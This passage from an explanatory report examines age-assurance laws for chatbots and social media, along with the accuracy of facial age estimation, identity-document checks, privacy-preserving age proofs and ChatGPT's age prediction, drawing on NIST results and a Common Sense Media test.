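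The dispute is about what kind of activity the law regulates. The opponents argue that it restricts access to speech, because apps carry news and educational material. The trial judge agreed and applied the strictest constitutional test, which few laws pass. The appeals court thought that downloading an app is at most a commercial transaction, even if the app is free, since users give up their data in exchange. On that view, Texas needs to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children. If this reasoning prevails, other states will find it easier to require checks in app stores. The reasoning would offer less support for a law requiring an age check before each chatbot conversation, because a conversation looks much more like speech than a download does.

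### Australia's minimum-age law in practice

Australia's law is the largest test so far of requiring platforms to look for under-age users. In January 2026, about a month after the law took effect, the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s, or nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15.

The number shows that platforms acted, but not how many children stopped using social media. One child can have several accounts, and some of these accounts were probably inactive. Before the law, a 14-year-old could join most platforms with a truthful birth date, and a platform could find that account by searching its own records. Finding a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 is much harder. The count combines both kinds of account, so it is weak evidence of how well platforms detect false ages. The law may also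 have taught some children that they can lose their account if they give their real age.

The California State Assembly's paper reports that some Australian teenagers moved to exempt apps with fewer safety controls. It also cites a 170% rise in virtual private network (VPN) traffic on the law's first day. VPNs can make a user appear to be in another country. The figure comes from a company that sells a VPN, and it doesn't separate teenagers from adults who wanted to avoid an age check. A better measure would be a survey that asked the same children about their use of apps, including exempt ones, before and after the law.

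Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* reported in June 2026 that Australia was doubling its A$49.5 million maximum penalty for platforms that don't comply. A higher fine gives platforms more reason to look for underage users, but also to restrict adults whose age is uncertain.

### Laws on chatbots and minors

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with social networks in mind, and the rules often don't cover chatbots. Australia's minimum-age law, for example, applies only to services whose sole purpose, or a significant purpose, is social interaction between users. The table lists the main rules that do cover chatbots.

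| Place | Rule and start date | What it requires for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California | Companion chatbot law, SB 243 (1 January 2026) | If the operator knows the user is a minor: a notice that the chatbot is AI, a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and measures against sexually explicit content |
| Australia | Industry codes on age-restricted material (9 March 2026) | Age checks where a companion chatbot can produce material such as pornography or content encouraging self-harm |
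| EU | AI Act (in stages from 2 February 2025) | No exploiting of weaknesses due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm; from August 2026, notice that the user is talking to an AI system |
| UK | Online Safety Act (children's duties from 25 July 2025) | Highly effective age checks for pornography and similar material, if the chatbot falls under the Act |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI (15 August 2023) | Effective steps to prevent minors from relying too heavily on the service or becoming addicted |

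California's law has the same weakness as COPPA. A 15-year-old who has entered an adult's birth date gets no break reminders, because the operator doesn't know that she is a minor. This should change somewhat in January 2027, when a chatbot app that receives an under-18 signal from a phone will count as knowing that the user is a minor and must use the signal to comply with other laws.

Some of SB 243's duties protect users of every age. For example, operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties are more dependable than the age-specific ones because they also protect minors the operator hasn't identified. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator for at least $1,000 per violation. In March 2026 California's legislature was also considering four bills that would restrict companion chatbots more tightly.

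The EU's AI Act doesn't require chatbots to check ages. The Digital Services Act does more to protect minors, but it covers online platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that only talks to each user privately doesn't clearly fit either category. European data protection law has filled part of the gap. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for letting children under 13 use it without safeguards. It is still one of the few penalties against a chatbot company over children's access.

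Ofcom's position has been that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A chatbot that meets none of these conditions is not covered, even if it gives a 13-year-old dangerous advice about dieting. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. That change alone would not cover the dieting advice, because much of what harms a 13-year-old is legal.

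Australia's codes are more specific because they name companion chatbots and require age assurance based on risk. In October 2025, the eSafety Commissioner had already sent legal notices requiring four companion chatbot companies, including the one behind Character.AI, to explain how they protected children. Outside testers who sign up with a false birth date can't compel a company to explain its methods.

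China's 2023 measures set a goal but no method for recognising minors. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published draft rules that would require chatbots with humanlike personalities to detect likely minors, move them to a minor mode and let users appeal against mistakes. Chatbots would also need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. The detection requirement would cover a child using a grandmother's identity, because the company would have to consider the user's behaviour as well as the name on the account.

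In the US Congress, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify all users' ages. The broader KIDS Act is less consistent. According to *孩子下載前的門* (2026), a Chinese-language essay on the Texas law, one part of the bill provides that a self-declared age isn't enough to identify minors, while another provides that certain sections shouldn't be read as requiring age verification. A compromise version presented in June 2026 kept a rule on labelling chatbots and required age checks for adult content.

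Lawsuits have sometimes led companies to change their chatbots sooner than these laws did. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Families had already sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide, and California's law had not yet taken effect. To enforce such a ban, a company still needs a way to identify teenagers who entered an adult's birth date.

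## Face scans and identity documents: how accurate age checks are

To find teenagers who enter an adult's birth date, a company needs evidence that is harder to fake, commonly a face scan or an identity document. A face scan takes seconds and works for people who have no identity document, but it is least reliable for users close to the age limit. A document gives an exact birth date, but a child can borrow somebody else's.

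### From a photograph to an estimated age

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, describes four stages in a face scan.

1. A face detector finds the head in the picture.
2. A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, not a printed photograph or a replayed video.
3. A neural network converts the pixels of the face into a number, such as 19.4.
4. A rule compares that number with a threshold and lets the user through or asks for further proof.

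The network learns from photographs labelled with people's true ages. It estimates the age of the person in each photograph, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the error. The developers don't specify which facial features it should use, so even they may not know why it estimates one person's age as 17 and another's as 23.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the main report on NIST's tests, distinguishes age estimation from face recognition. Face recognition compares two pictures to check whether they show the same person. Age estimation needs only one picture and no name, and the company can delete the picture straight afterwards.

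A developer could also train a network to judge whether a person is over 18 without estimating an age first. NIST's test allows such yes-or-no classifiers, but they did no better than software that estimates an age and compares it with the limit.

### Why average error is the wrong measure

Developers often advertise their mean absolute error, which is the average gap in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction. Suppose an algorithm has a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, which is typical of the better ones for young adults. Suppose also that its errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that it overestimates people's ages as often as it underestimates them. The standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the errors spread, is then

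σ = 2.5 × √(π/2) ≈ 3.1 years.

A 16-year-old is two years below the limit of 18, or 0.64 standard deviations. About 26% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 26% of 16-year-olds would pass the check. About 26% of 20-year-olds would fail it, because they are two years above the limit and the curve is symmetric.

For this reason, companies often set a challenge age above the legal limit and ask anyone who looks younger than that for further proof. When the legal limit is 18, the challenge age is usually 25. That is nine years, or 2.9 standard deviations, above a 16-year-old's true age, so only about 0.2% of 16-year-olds would pass without further proof. But about 94% of 20-year-olds would also get an estimate below 25 and have to give further proof.

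The average error doesn't show how many minors will pass an age check, because only large overestimates let a 16-year-old through, while the average also counts underestimates and small mistakes. In NIST's tests on photographs from US immigration offices, an algorithm by the company Innovatrics had a mean absolute error of 2.3 years for people aged 18 to 24, compared with 2.6 for one by its competitor Idemia. Yet a check that passed anyone estimated to be 25 or over would have let through 4.8% of 17-year-olds with the Innovatrics algorithm, two and a half times the 1.9% with Idemia's.

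### What NIST measured

NIST runs developers' algorithms on its own servers, using about eleven million photographs from US visa offices in Mexico, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST (2026) defines the false positive rate FPR(x, y) as the proportion of x-year-olds whom an algorithm estimates to be y or older. If the age limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, FPR(17, 25) is the share of 17-year-olds who become missed minors. The false negative rate FNR(x, y) is the proportion of x-year-olds whom the algorithm estimates to be younger than y. A 20-year-old who counts towards FNR(20, 25) becomes a restricted adult only if she can't or won't give further proof of her age.

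The table compares the bell-curve calculation with results that Hanaoka and colleagues published in an August 2025 update, for the same two algorithms and the immigration office photographs. Each figure is the share of people of that age whose estimated age is 25 or over.

| True age | Bell-curve calculation | Idemia (002) | Innovatrics (001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
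| 16 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 17 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 10.2% | 16.8% |

The measured rates are higher than the calculated rates at every age. The Innovatrics figures differ most, proportionally, for the youngest, at about thirty times the calculated rate at 14 compared with about three times at 20. Both algorithms were among the better of the 33 in that update. The median algorithm estimated that 7.8% of 17-year-olds were 25 or over, and the worst estimated that 52% were.

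In May 2026 a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest Challenge 25 rate, at 1.7% (plus or minus 1 percentage point), according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This rate appears to be for 17-year-olds, because the range Biometric Update gave for the first algorithms in the same test, 4.7% to 35.3%, matches the column for that age in NIST's report. It should therefore be compared with the 0.5% calculated for 17-year-olds, not the 0.2% for 16-year-olds. Dermalog's two earlier algorithms had judged 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, so the company improved greatly within about a year. But its new rate is hardly better than the 1.9% Idemia had reached by August 2025, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

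NIST's age estimation results, updated again on 29 July 2026, still show no single best algorithm. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings change with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold. The leader also varied by measure in an earlier round, when Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16 and Idemia had the lowest Challenge 25 rate, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. An international standard for comparing age assurance systems was still a public draft in September 2026, according to McConvey (2026), in *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis, now in public draft*.

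### Why real errors are larger than the calculation

A small part of the gap arises because people round their ages down, so the average 17-year-old is about seventeen and a half. Allowing for this raises the calculated rate from 0.5% to about 0.9%. Dermalog's 1.7% is then about twice the calculated rate, and its margin of error extends nearly down to the original 0.5%. The best algorithm may therefore roughly fit the bell curve, but most are far from it.

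A more important reason is that an algorithm can be unbiased on average but overestimate the ages of some groups and underestimate those of others. Suppose it makes people in one group look three years too old on average, and that one user in five belongs to this group. Then 5.5% of 17-year-olds in the group would pass as 25, compared with 0.5% of other 17-year-olds, so the overall rate would be about 1.5%. The number of missed minors would nearly triple, but the mean absolute error, which is the figure in the developer's advertising, would rise only from 2.5 to about 2.7 years.

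NIST's results contain gaps between groups that are larger than this. The Innovatrics algorithm put 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa at 25 or over, but only 2% of boys from the same region and almost no boys born in Eastern Europe. The worst case was an early algorithm by Neurotechnology, whose rate for 17-year-old boys ranged from 6% for those born in Eastern Europe to 84% for those born in West Africa. Some of these groups are small, and the figure for East African girls has a margin of four percentage points either way. (NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It doesn't try to measure skin tone from the photographs, partly because many other features of a face also affect the estimate.)

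Most algorithms also give teenage girls higher age estimates than boys. In the August 2025 update, Yoti's most recent algorithm classified 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or over, compared with 0.8% of boys. A youth mode that relied on it would miss girls at seven times the rate for boys. A few algorithms give boys higher estimates instead. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that the gaps between groups were shrinking in the newest algorithms.

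Errors also persist across photographs of the same person. NIST bought 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself almost every day since 2000, always in nearly the same pose. The first six algorithms tested all overestimated his age, typically by around five years, and very few photographs produced an estimate below his true age. If the software overestimated a 17-year-old's age by the same amount, its typical estimate would be 22.

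Kalina's estimated age also changed from one day to the next, typically by 1.6 to 2.9 years depending on the algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that clothing, hair, lighting and camera noise caused these changes. In a one-minute video of another man, the estimates varied even while he sat almost still, and they varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned.

This matters if a teenager can try again. Suppose a 17-year-old has a 4.8% chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent. After five attempts, the chance of having passed at least once is

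1 − 0.952⁵ ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

Real attempts are not independent, because some teenagers consistently look young to the software and would fail every time, so the average would be lower than 22%. But a teenager who looks 23 to the software has a good chance of getting through by changing the lighting. NIST's rates come from single archived photographs, so they leave this out, and they also exclude disguises and make-up. A company that wants to keep its error rate close to NIST's should limit attempts, or combine the estimates from all of them instead of accepting the highest.

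Live scans also have an advantage because an app can ask the user to move closer or turn on a light, while NIST has to use the photographs it has. Officers take the border photographs with a webcam, often in poor lighting and with the person's head at an angle, and most algorithms do worse on them than on the immigration office portraits. Yoti's average error for young adults was 3.3 years on the portraits and 4.3 on the border photographs, while Idemia's rose only from 2.6 to 2.7. A good phone selfie is probably closer in quality to the portraits, and a picture from a cheap laptop closer to the border photographs.

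### The price of a higher challenge age

Hanaoka and colleagues compare the share of minors who pass an age check with the share of adults who must give further proof when the age limit is 18. They average the rates for ages 13 to 17, giving less weight to younger children because they are less likely to try, and average the rates for ages 18 to 71 equally. With Yoti's algorithm, raising the challenge age (the estimated age below which a person must give further proof) from 25 to 31 cut the share of minors who passed from 1.6% to 0.1%, but raised the share of adults challenged from 9.2% to 21.6%.

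On a hypothetical service with a million adults and 100,000 minors in the same proportions, the higher challenge age would stop about 1,500 more minors but require further proof from about 124,000 more adults, or about 80 for each additional minor stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the minors would otherwise see and how burdensome the second check is for adults. The higher age is easier to justify for pornography than for an assistant's ordinary answers about homework.

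The average for adults also doesn't show that young adults face most of the challenges. Idemia's algorithm, with a challenge age of 25, asked 14% of adults for further proof. If it had challenged every adult under 25 and nobody older, the figure would have been 13%, because ages 18 to 24 make up seven of the 54 ages in NIST's average. It challenged about 90% of 20-year-olds. Face scans therefore spare most people over 30 from showing a document, but they spare few students.

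A chatbot popular with young people would have to ask far more than 14% of its adult users for a second age check. Under the bell-curve calculation, about 86% of people aged 18 to 24 get an age estimate below 25. If that age group made up 40% of the chatbot's adult users, about a third of all its adult users would need a second check, not counting anyone 25 or older.

### A limit of 16 and Australia's trial

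Face scans are harder to use for an age limit of 16, like the one in Australia's social media law, because the groups they must separate are so close in age. Rijo notes that, according to Ofcom, current methods tell adults from under-18s reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Children's ages are easier to estimate in one respect, though, because faces change quickly in childhood. On visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm in NIST's first round was off by about four months on average for babies, but by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

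Before its law took effect, Australia commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which published its final report in 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-checking products, examined more than 60 technologies from 48 providers. Unlike NIST's test, the trial also covered document checks, inference from behaviour and parental controls. It concluded that age assurance can work in Australia, but that no single method suits every service.

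For face scans, the trial described a grey zone of two to three years on either side of the limit, where the estimate alone is too uncertain to decide who passes. The bell-curve calculation suggests why. With a threshold of 16 and an average error of 2.5 years, 26% of 14-year-olds and 17% of 13-year-olds would pass, and the same shares of 18- and 19-year-olds would fail. The trial also found lower accuracy near the limit for women and girls and for people who are not white, consistent with the general pattern in NIST's results.

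A challenge age helps less when the age limit is 16 than when it is 18. If a platform set its challenge age at 19 for a limit of 16, about 5.5% of 14-year-olds would still pass under the same calculation, and about 74% of 17-year-olds would have to give further proof. A challenged 20-year-old can usually show a driving licence, but a 17-year-old often has neither a licence nor a credit card. For many 16- and 17-year-olds, platforms therefore have to accept more errors or rely on other evidence, such as the age of the account or a parent's confirmation.

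The trial's positive conclusion can therefore be true even if age checks are often wrong about the children the law most concerns. A platform can tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old quickly and privately, and most of its users may be that easy to sort, so its overall accuracy can look good even if it often misjudges 15-year-olds. A company that reports accuracy for a youth mode should give a separate figure for each year of age.

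### What an identity document proves

A thorough document check has three parts. First, software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. Second, if the document has a chip, as modern passports do, a phone can read it and check the issuing state's digital signature, which won't match if anyone has changed the data. Third, the user takes a selfie, and face recognition software compares it with the photograph in the document. If these checks pass, the company has good evidence that the document is genuine and belongs to the person in front of the camera.

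Simpler checks are weaker evidence of a user's age. If a service accepts a picture of a driving licence without a selfie, a 15-year-old can submit a picture of her father's. Rijo lists other methods that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective, including credit card checks, checks with a bank or mobile phone operator, and estimates based on a user's email address. These can confirm that an adult holds a card or a phone contract, but not necessarily that the adult is opening the account. A card check is stronger if the bank asks the cardholder to approve it.

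An older brother can get a child past even a thorough check by holding up his own passport, taking the selfie and handing the phone back to the child. People who rent accounts in China exploit the same weakness. The service could ask for a new selfie from time to time and compare it with the first, but it would then have to keep a record of the user's face.

The second check can easily matter more than the face scan. If p is the share of minors who pass the scan and q is the share of the rest who get through the second check, the share of missed minors is

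m = p + (1 − p)·q.

Suppose 2% of 17-year-olds pass the face scan as adults, and 10% of the others get through with a borrowed document. In total, about 12% get through. A perfect face scan would reduce that only to 10%, while a second check that stopped half of the borrowers would reduce it to about 7%. NIST's tests measure how often teenagers pass a face scan, but no comparable public benchmark measures how often they pass with a relative's document.

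With an age limit of 18, adults who look young and have no suitable document can be wrongly kept in the youth mode. A 19-year-old who doesn't drive or travel abroad, for example, may have no way to leave it. A 45-year-old without documents passes the face scan and never has to show any. Minors don't need documents, because they belong in the youth mode anyway.

### Stored documents and breaches

Document checks also create collections of images that are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had accessed data held by an outside customer service provider. The data included photographs of government IDs from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. A passport number, home address or face is harder to change than a stolen password.

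Deleting each image as soon as the check is finished would remove most of this risk. Appeals make that harder, because a reviewer can't re-examine a rejected licence once its image has been deleted, and most people who appeal are adults whom the first check got wrong. (In ChatGPT, an outside company called Persona handles the documents and selfies of users who want to correct their age.) Australia's trial also found that some providers were building tools to let regulators or police retrace how individuals had proved their age, although nobody had yet asked for this. The trial's report warned that this could lead companies to collect and keep too much data.

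Face scans carry less of this risk because the software needs the picture for only a moment. But a high challenge age reduces this advantage. In the earlier example, raising the challenge age to 31 would have meant asking 124,000 more adults for proof, and many of them would have sent a document.

### Proofs of age that hide the person's identity

Cryptography lets people prove their age without sending a document to every service. An organisation that already knows a person's birth date, such as a government office or a bank, issues a signed digital credential, which stays on the person's phone. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone sends only a signed statement that its owner is over 18, and the website checks the signature with the issuer's public key. The website doesn't receive the person's name or birth date, and the issuer doesn't have to learn which website asked.

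In this simple version, if the phone sends the same signed statement to two websites, they can compare the signatures and discover that they have the same visitor. One solution is to give the phone a batch of statements, each with a different signature, and have it use each statement only once. The websites can then no longer match visits by signature, but the issuer could still recognise its own signatures if a website passed them on.

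A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap too. It is a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the phone proves the following statement:

*I hold a credential with a valid signature from this issuer, and the birth date in it is at least 18 years before today.*

The website receives neither the signature nor the birth date. It sends a new random number that the phone must include in the proof, so nobody can record a proof and reuse it. Because every proof looks different, the issuer and the website can't work out who visited from the proofs alone, even together. In July 2025 the European Commission published a blueprint for a similar age verification app, and Google released open-source software for zero-knowledge proofs of age.

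The proof protects the user's identity, but it doesn't show who is holding the phone. A child who knows the code to her mother's phone can produce a valid proof. The wallet app can ask for a fingerprint or face scan first, but this helps only if the mother's is the only one registered on the phone and she doesn't unlock the phone for her child.

Strong anonymity also makes sharing harder to spot. If proofs reveal nothing about who made them, a service can't detect that one adult's phone has produced proofs for a thousand teenagers' accounts. The issuer could limit how many proofs a phone can make in a day. Or the phone could attach a code that stays the same for one service but differs between services, so each service could allow only a few accounts per adult. But the code would also let a service link all the accounts an adult opened there, and some adults have good reasons to keep theirs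 separate.

An anonymous proof of age also requires someone to establish the birth date first, usually from an official document, so people without documents are no better off. People without a recent phone may be worse off if services accept only these proofs. The proof protects privacy only during the age check, and a chatbot that receives one may still have the user's email address, payment details and months of conversations.

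## Predicting age from conversations and account activity

Months of conversations can also be evidence of a user's age. Someone who asks for help with seventh-grade fractions, logs in straight after school and mentions that her mother drives her to football practice is probably not 19, whatever birth date she entered. Age inference uses such clues, so it needs no camera or document and can cover every account. But most of the clues are weak, and the company often cannot check whether it guessed right.

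### Training a classifier on doubtful labels

ChatGPT predicts a user's age from signals that include how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

Such a system turns the clues into numbers, such as the share of messages sent during school hours. A classifier, a model that sorts things into groups, combines these numbers into a score for each account. The company then puts every account that scores above a chosen threshold into the youth mode. Developers train the classifier much as they train face-scan software, but on accounts labelled "minor" or "adult" instead of photographs labelled with ages.

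An age classifier's main weakness is its training labels. The easiest label to obtain is the declared birth date, but the classifier is meant to find children who gave a false one. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors, and 32% of those minors claim to be adults, the share Ofcom found on British social media profiles. The training examples labelled "adult" then include 32,000 children, so the classifier partly learns to treat childlike behaviour as adult. If stated age is also an input, the classifier can match the labels perfectly by copying it, and will then miss every child who claims to be an adult.

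False labels also distort the measured error rate. If the classifier correctly flags 28,000 of those 32,000 children, a comparison with their declared birth dates will count all 28,000 as adults flagged by mistake.

Verified ages are more reliable, but they come mostly from adults, who verify their age to escape restrictions. Minors have no reason to do so and often lack documents. A company could recruit families who agree to share their children's real ages, which would give accurate labels but a much smaller sample.

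### ChatGPT's system and its appeal process

In September 2025, OpenAI set out its plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which ranked teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. It began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU within weeks. Constantin reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that, since August, accounts predicted to belong to under-18s have moved automatically into ChatGPT for Teens.

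Predictions can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be switched to the teen version. OpenAI then emails the user and prompts them to verify their age. The identity firm Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI says it receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images.

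Each time OpenAI repeats its age prediction, it has another chance to identify a minor, but also to misjudge an adult. If each adult had an independent 1% chance of being flagged every month, about 11% would be flagged at least once within a year. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put some adults, including paying subscribers, in its teen version, and that some objected to sending a selfie. These complaints show that adults are misclassified, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

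After a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so adults don't have to prove their age again. But a 16-year-old who looks old enough to pass the selfie check, or whose brother takes it for her, will also keep the adult version, even if every later conversation is about school and age prediction might otherwise have caught the mistake. The appeal therefore has the same weaknesses as face scans and borrowed documents.

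### What other companies disclose

Google announced in July 2025 that YouTube would estimate the ages of users in the United States from the videos they search for, the categories they watch and how old their account is. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a government document, a selfie or a credit card. Meta said in 2022 that its classifier used clues such as the age mentioned in friends' birthday messages. These messages are better evidence than most of the clues ChatGPT uses, because a friend usually knows how old someone is. In April 2025, Meta began using AI to find teenagers on Instagram who had entered adult birth dates. Both YouTube and Instagram have had complaints from adults judged to be under age, according to TechRadar.

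Character.AI said in October 2025 that it had built its own age model and would combine it with outside tools, including Persona. It named fewer clues than Google or Meta did. Anthropic, by contrast, requires users of its Claude app to be adults and has no youth mode. In December 2025 it said that its classifiers flag users who state in a conversation that they are under 18, and that it disables an account after a review confirms this. It was also developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is under 18.

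An adult mistaken for a minor on YouTube loses some features until she verifies her age, but on Claude she could lose her account, so reviewing a flag before acting on it is more important there. None of these announcements gave an error rate, so we can't tell from them which system works best.

### Where the 12% figure comes from

The only widely quoted error rate for such a system is for OpenAI's, which reportedly classed about 12% of minors as adults. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report in early 2026, which relied on inside sources, according to Futurism. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the system made this many errors "at one point", so the rate may have changed since.

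OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The first claim is hard to check because OpenAI has not published an official figure to replace the 12%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) instead gives an error rate of about 10%, which it takes to mean that one in ten users could be misclassified. That would be a different measure from the 12%, which refers only to minors. A rate among all users depends mostly on how often adults are misclassified, because there are far more of them.

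Press reports combined the 12% with an estimate of about 100 million under-age users a week and concluded that millions of minors could be misclassified. The total would be 12 million if 12% of all minors ended up in the adult version, but minors who enter their real age get the teen version without any prediction. If a third of minors claim to be adults and the system misses 12% of those, the total is about 4 million. It could be well above that, because the system uses the stated birth date as a clue, and a false one makes these minors harder to find.

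The error rate received so much attention because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the mode in October 2025, but after two delays the company shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that The Next Web describes. Besides the problems with age prediction, advisers warned about unhealthy emotional attachment, engineers struggled to filter out illegal sexual scenarios, and investors doubted that the revenue justified the risk. The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

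Adult mode would have raised the rate at which minors whom age prediction misses receive unsuitable replies (*a* in the exposure formula from the first section). The same 12% miss rate is therefore less harmful without adult mode.

### Why many flagged accounts belong to adults

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, and its classifier misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The 12% is the Journal's figure, and the other two are assumptions. (The 10% does fit the reported numbers for ChatGPT, which claims over a billion weekly users.)

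- Missed minors: 0.12 × 100,000 = 12,000
- Minors correctly flagged: 0.88 × 100,000 = 88,000
- Adults wrongly flagged: 0.05 × 900,000 = 45,000

About a third of the 133,000 accounts the classifier flags belong to adults. A minor is far more likely to be flagged than an adult, but there are nine times as many adults. If minors held only 2% of the accounts, about three quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults at the same error rates. In a test where half the speakers are minors, like the one by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, adults would make up only about 5% of those flagged.

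The company can miss fewer minors by lowering the threshold, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors. The next table shows how many more if the scores of minors and adults each followed a bell curve of the same width.

| Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (12,000) | 5% (45,000) | 34% |
| 5% (5,000) | 12% (108,000) | 53% |
| 1% (1,000) | 31% (280,000) | 74% |

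Moving from the first row to the second identifies 7,000 more minors but restricts 63,000 more adults, or nine per additional minor. Moving from the second to the third restricts about 43 more adults per additional minor. Most of these adults would probably be students and other young people whose habits resemble a teenager's.

The share of minors a system misses therefore means little without the share of adults it mistakes for minors. A company could report missing only 1% of minors even if it placed nearly a third of its adult users in the youth mode. OpenAI has not disclosed either rate.

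### How well text reveals age

Researchers were estimating writers' ages long before chatbots existed. Schler, Koppel and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging*, trained software on the posts of thousands of bloggers. The software distinguished writers aged 13 to 17 from those aged 23 to 27 with about 87% accuracy, and from those aged 33 to 47 with more than 96%. But the researchers excluded bloggers aged 18 to 22, the adults who are hardest to tell apart from minors.

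Modern language models can pick up such clues without special training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer personal attributes such as age, location and income. Its first guess was right in up to 85% of cases. Today's models are stronger and probably do better. But the 85% figure combines several attributes and doesn't measure how often a model would mistake a 17-year-old for a 19-year-old.

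Chats also often contain less personal information than blogs and forum comments. Many chatbot users only ask for a recipe or paste in an essay question, and no classifier could determine someone's age from a question about how long to boil pasta. A classifier can wait for more conversations, but until then the user stays in whichever version the service chose at the start.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), funded by the Australian government, describes age inference as three steps: finding a fact about a person, confirming that it belongs to this user, and drawing a conclusion about the user's age. For example, a user whose name and address match an entry on the electoral roll is probably at least 18, because Australians can't vote before 18.

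The trial rated evidence tied to a legal minimum age, such as having a credit card or being on the electoral roll, as strong. It rated school enrolment as moderate and patterns of account activity as weak, useful mainly alongside other evidence. It gave only "low confidence" to language analysis that identifies preteens by their slang. Most of the clues OpenAI lists for ChatGPT are weaker kinds of evidence. Stronger evidence can also mislead if it belongs to someone else in the household or is out of date, such as a five-year-old school record.

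The trial's main finding, that age inference is "viable and effective" in many situations, is based on little evidence of accuracy. The evaluators read documents from nine providers and interviewed them, but they did no hands-on testing and didn't check the providers' accuracy with real or artificial data. The summary still states that several participants "demonstrated high accuracy". The trial is useful for comparing kinds of evidence and for describing good design, such as sending people near the age limit to a stronger check, but it can't show how many children any of these systems would miss.

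### The switching test

Between late August and late September 2026, testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried to find out what it takes for ChatGPT to move a child out of the adult version. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how they registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then behaved like young teenagers.

Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and outside school hours. They asked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and mentioned needing permission and lifts from their parents. Eventually they stated that they were 13 and in middle school.

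Geoffrey Fowler, who repeated the Instagram test for The Washington Post and now writes for Common Sense Media, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies. One reply began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing". But the accounts stayed classed as adult, ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their age, and they saw no change in its safeguards.

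OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, users get added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). If those protections were on from the first day, the testers would not have seen them appear.

The reply shows that the product differs from the original plan. In September 2025 OpenAI said that if it was not confident about someone's age, it would "default to the under-18 experience". By January 2026 it was instead promising "a safer experience", and the interim protections are evidently a third, milder arrangement. Neither the January announcement nor the current help page mentions a two-week wait.

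The test is good evidence that ChatGPT does not quickly recognise a child who has registered as an adult, but it can't show how many such children the system eventually misses. The testers stopped after seven days, and the accounts might have switched later. Adults also wrote the prompts from a script, so the timing and style of their messages may not have resembled a real child's. A month-long repeat would test OpenAI's explanation directly.

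Common Sense Media is a campaigning organisation, but ABC News notes in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that it receives funding from OpenAI. This funding makes it harder to dismiss the result as the work of an opponent.

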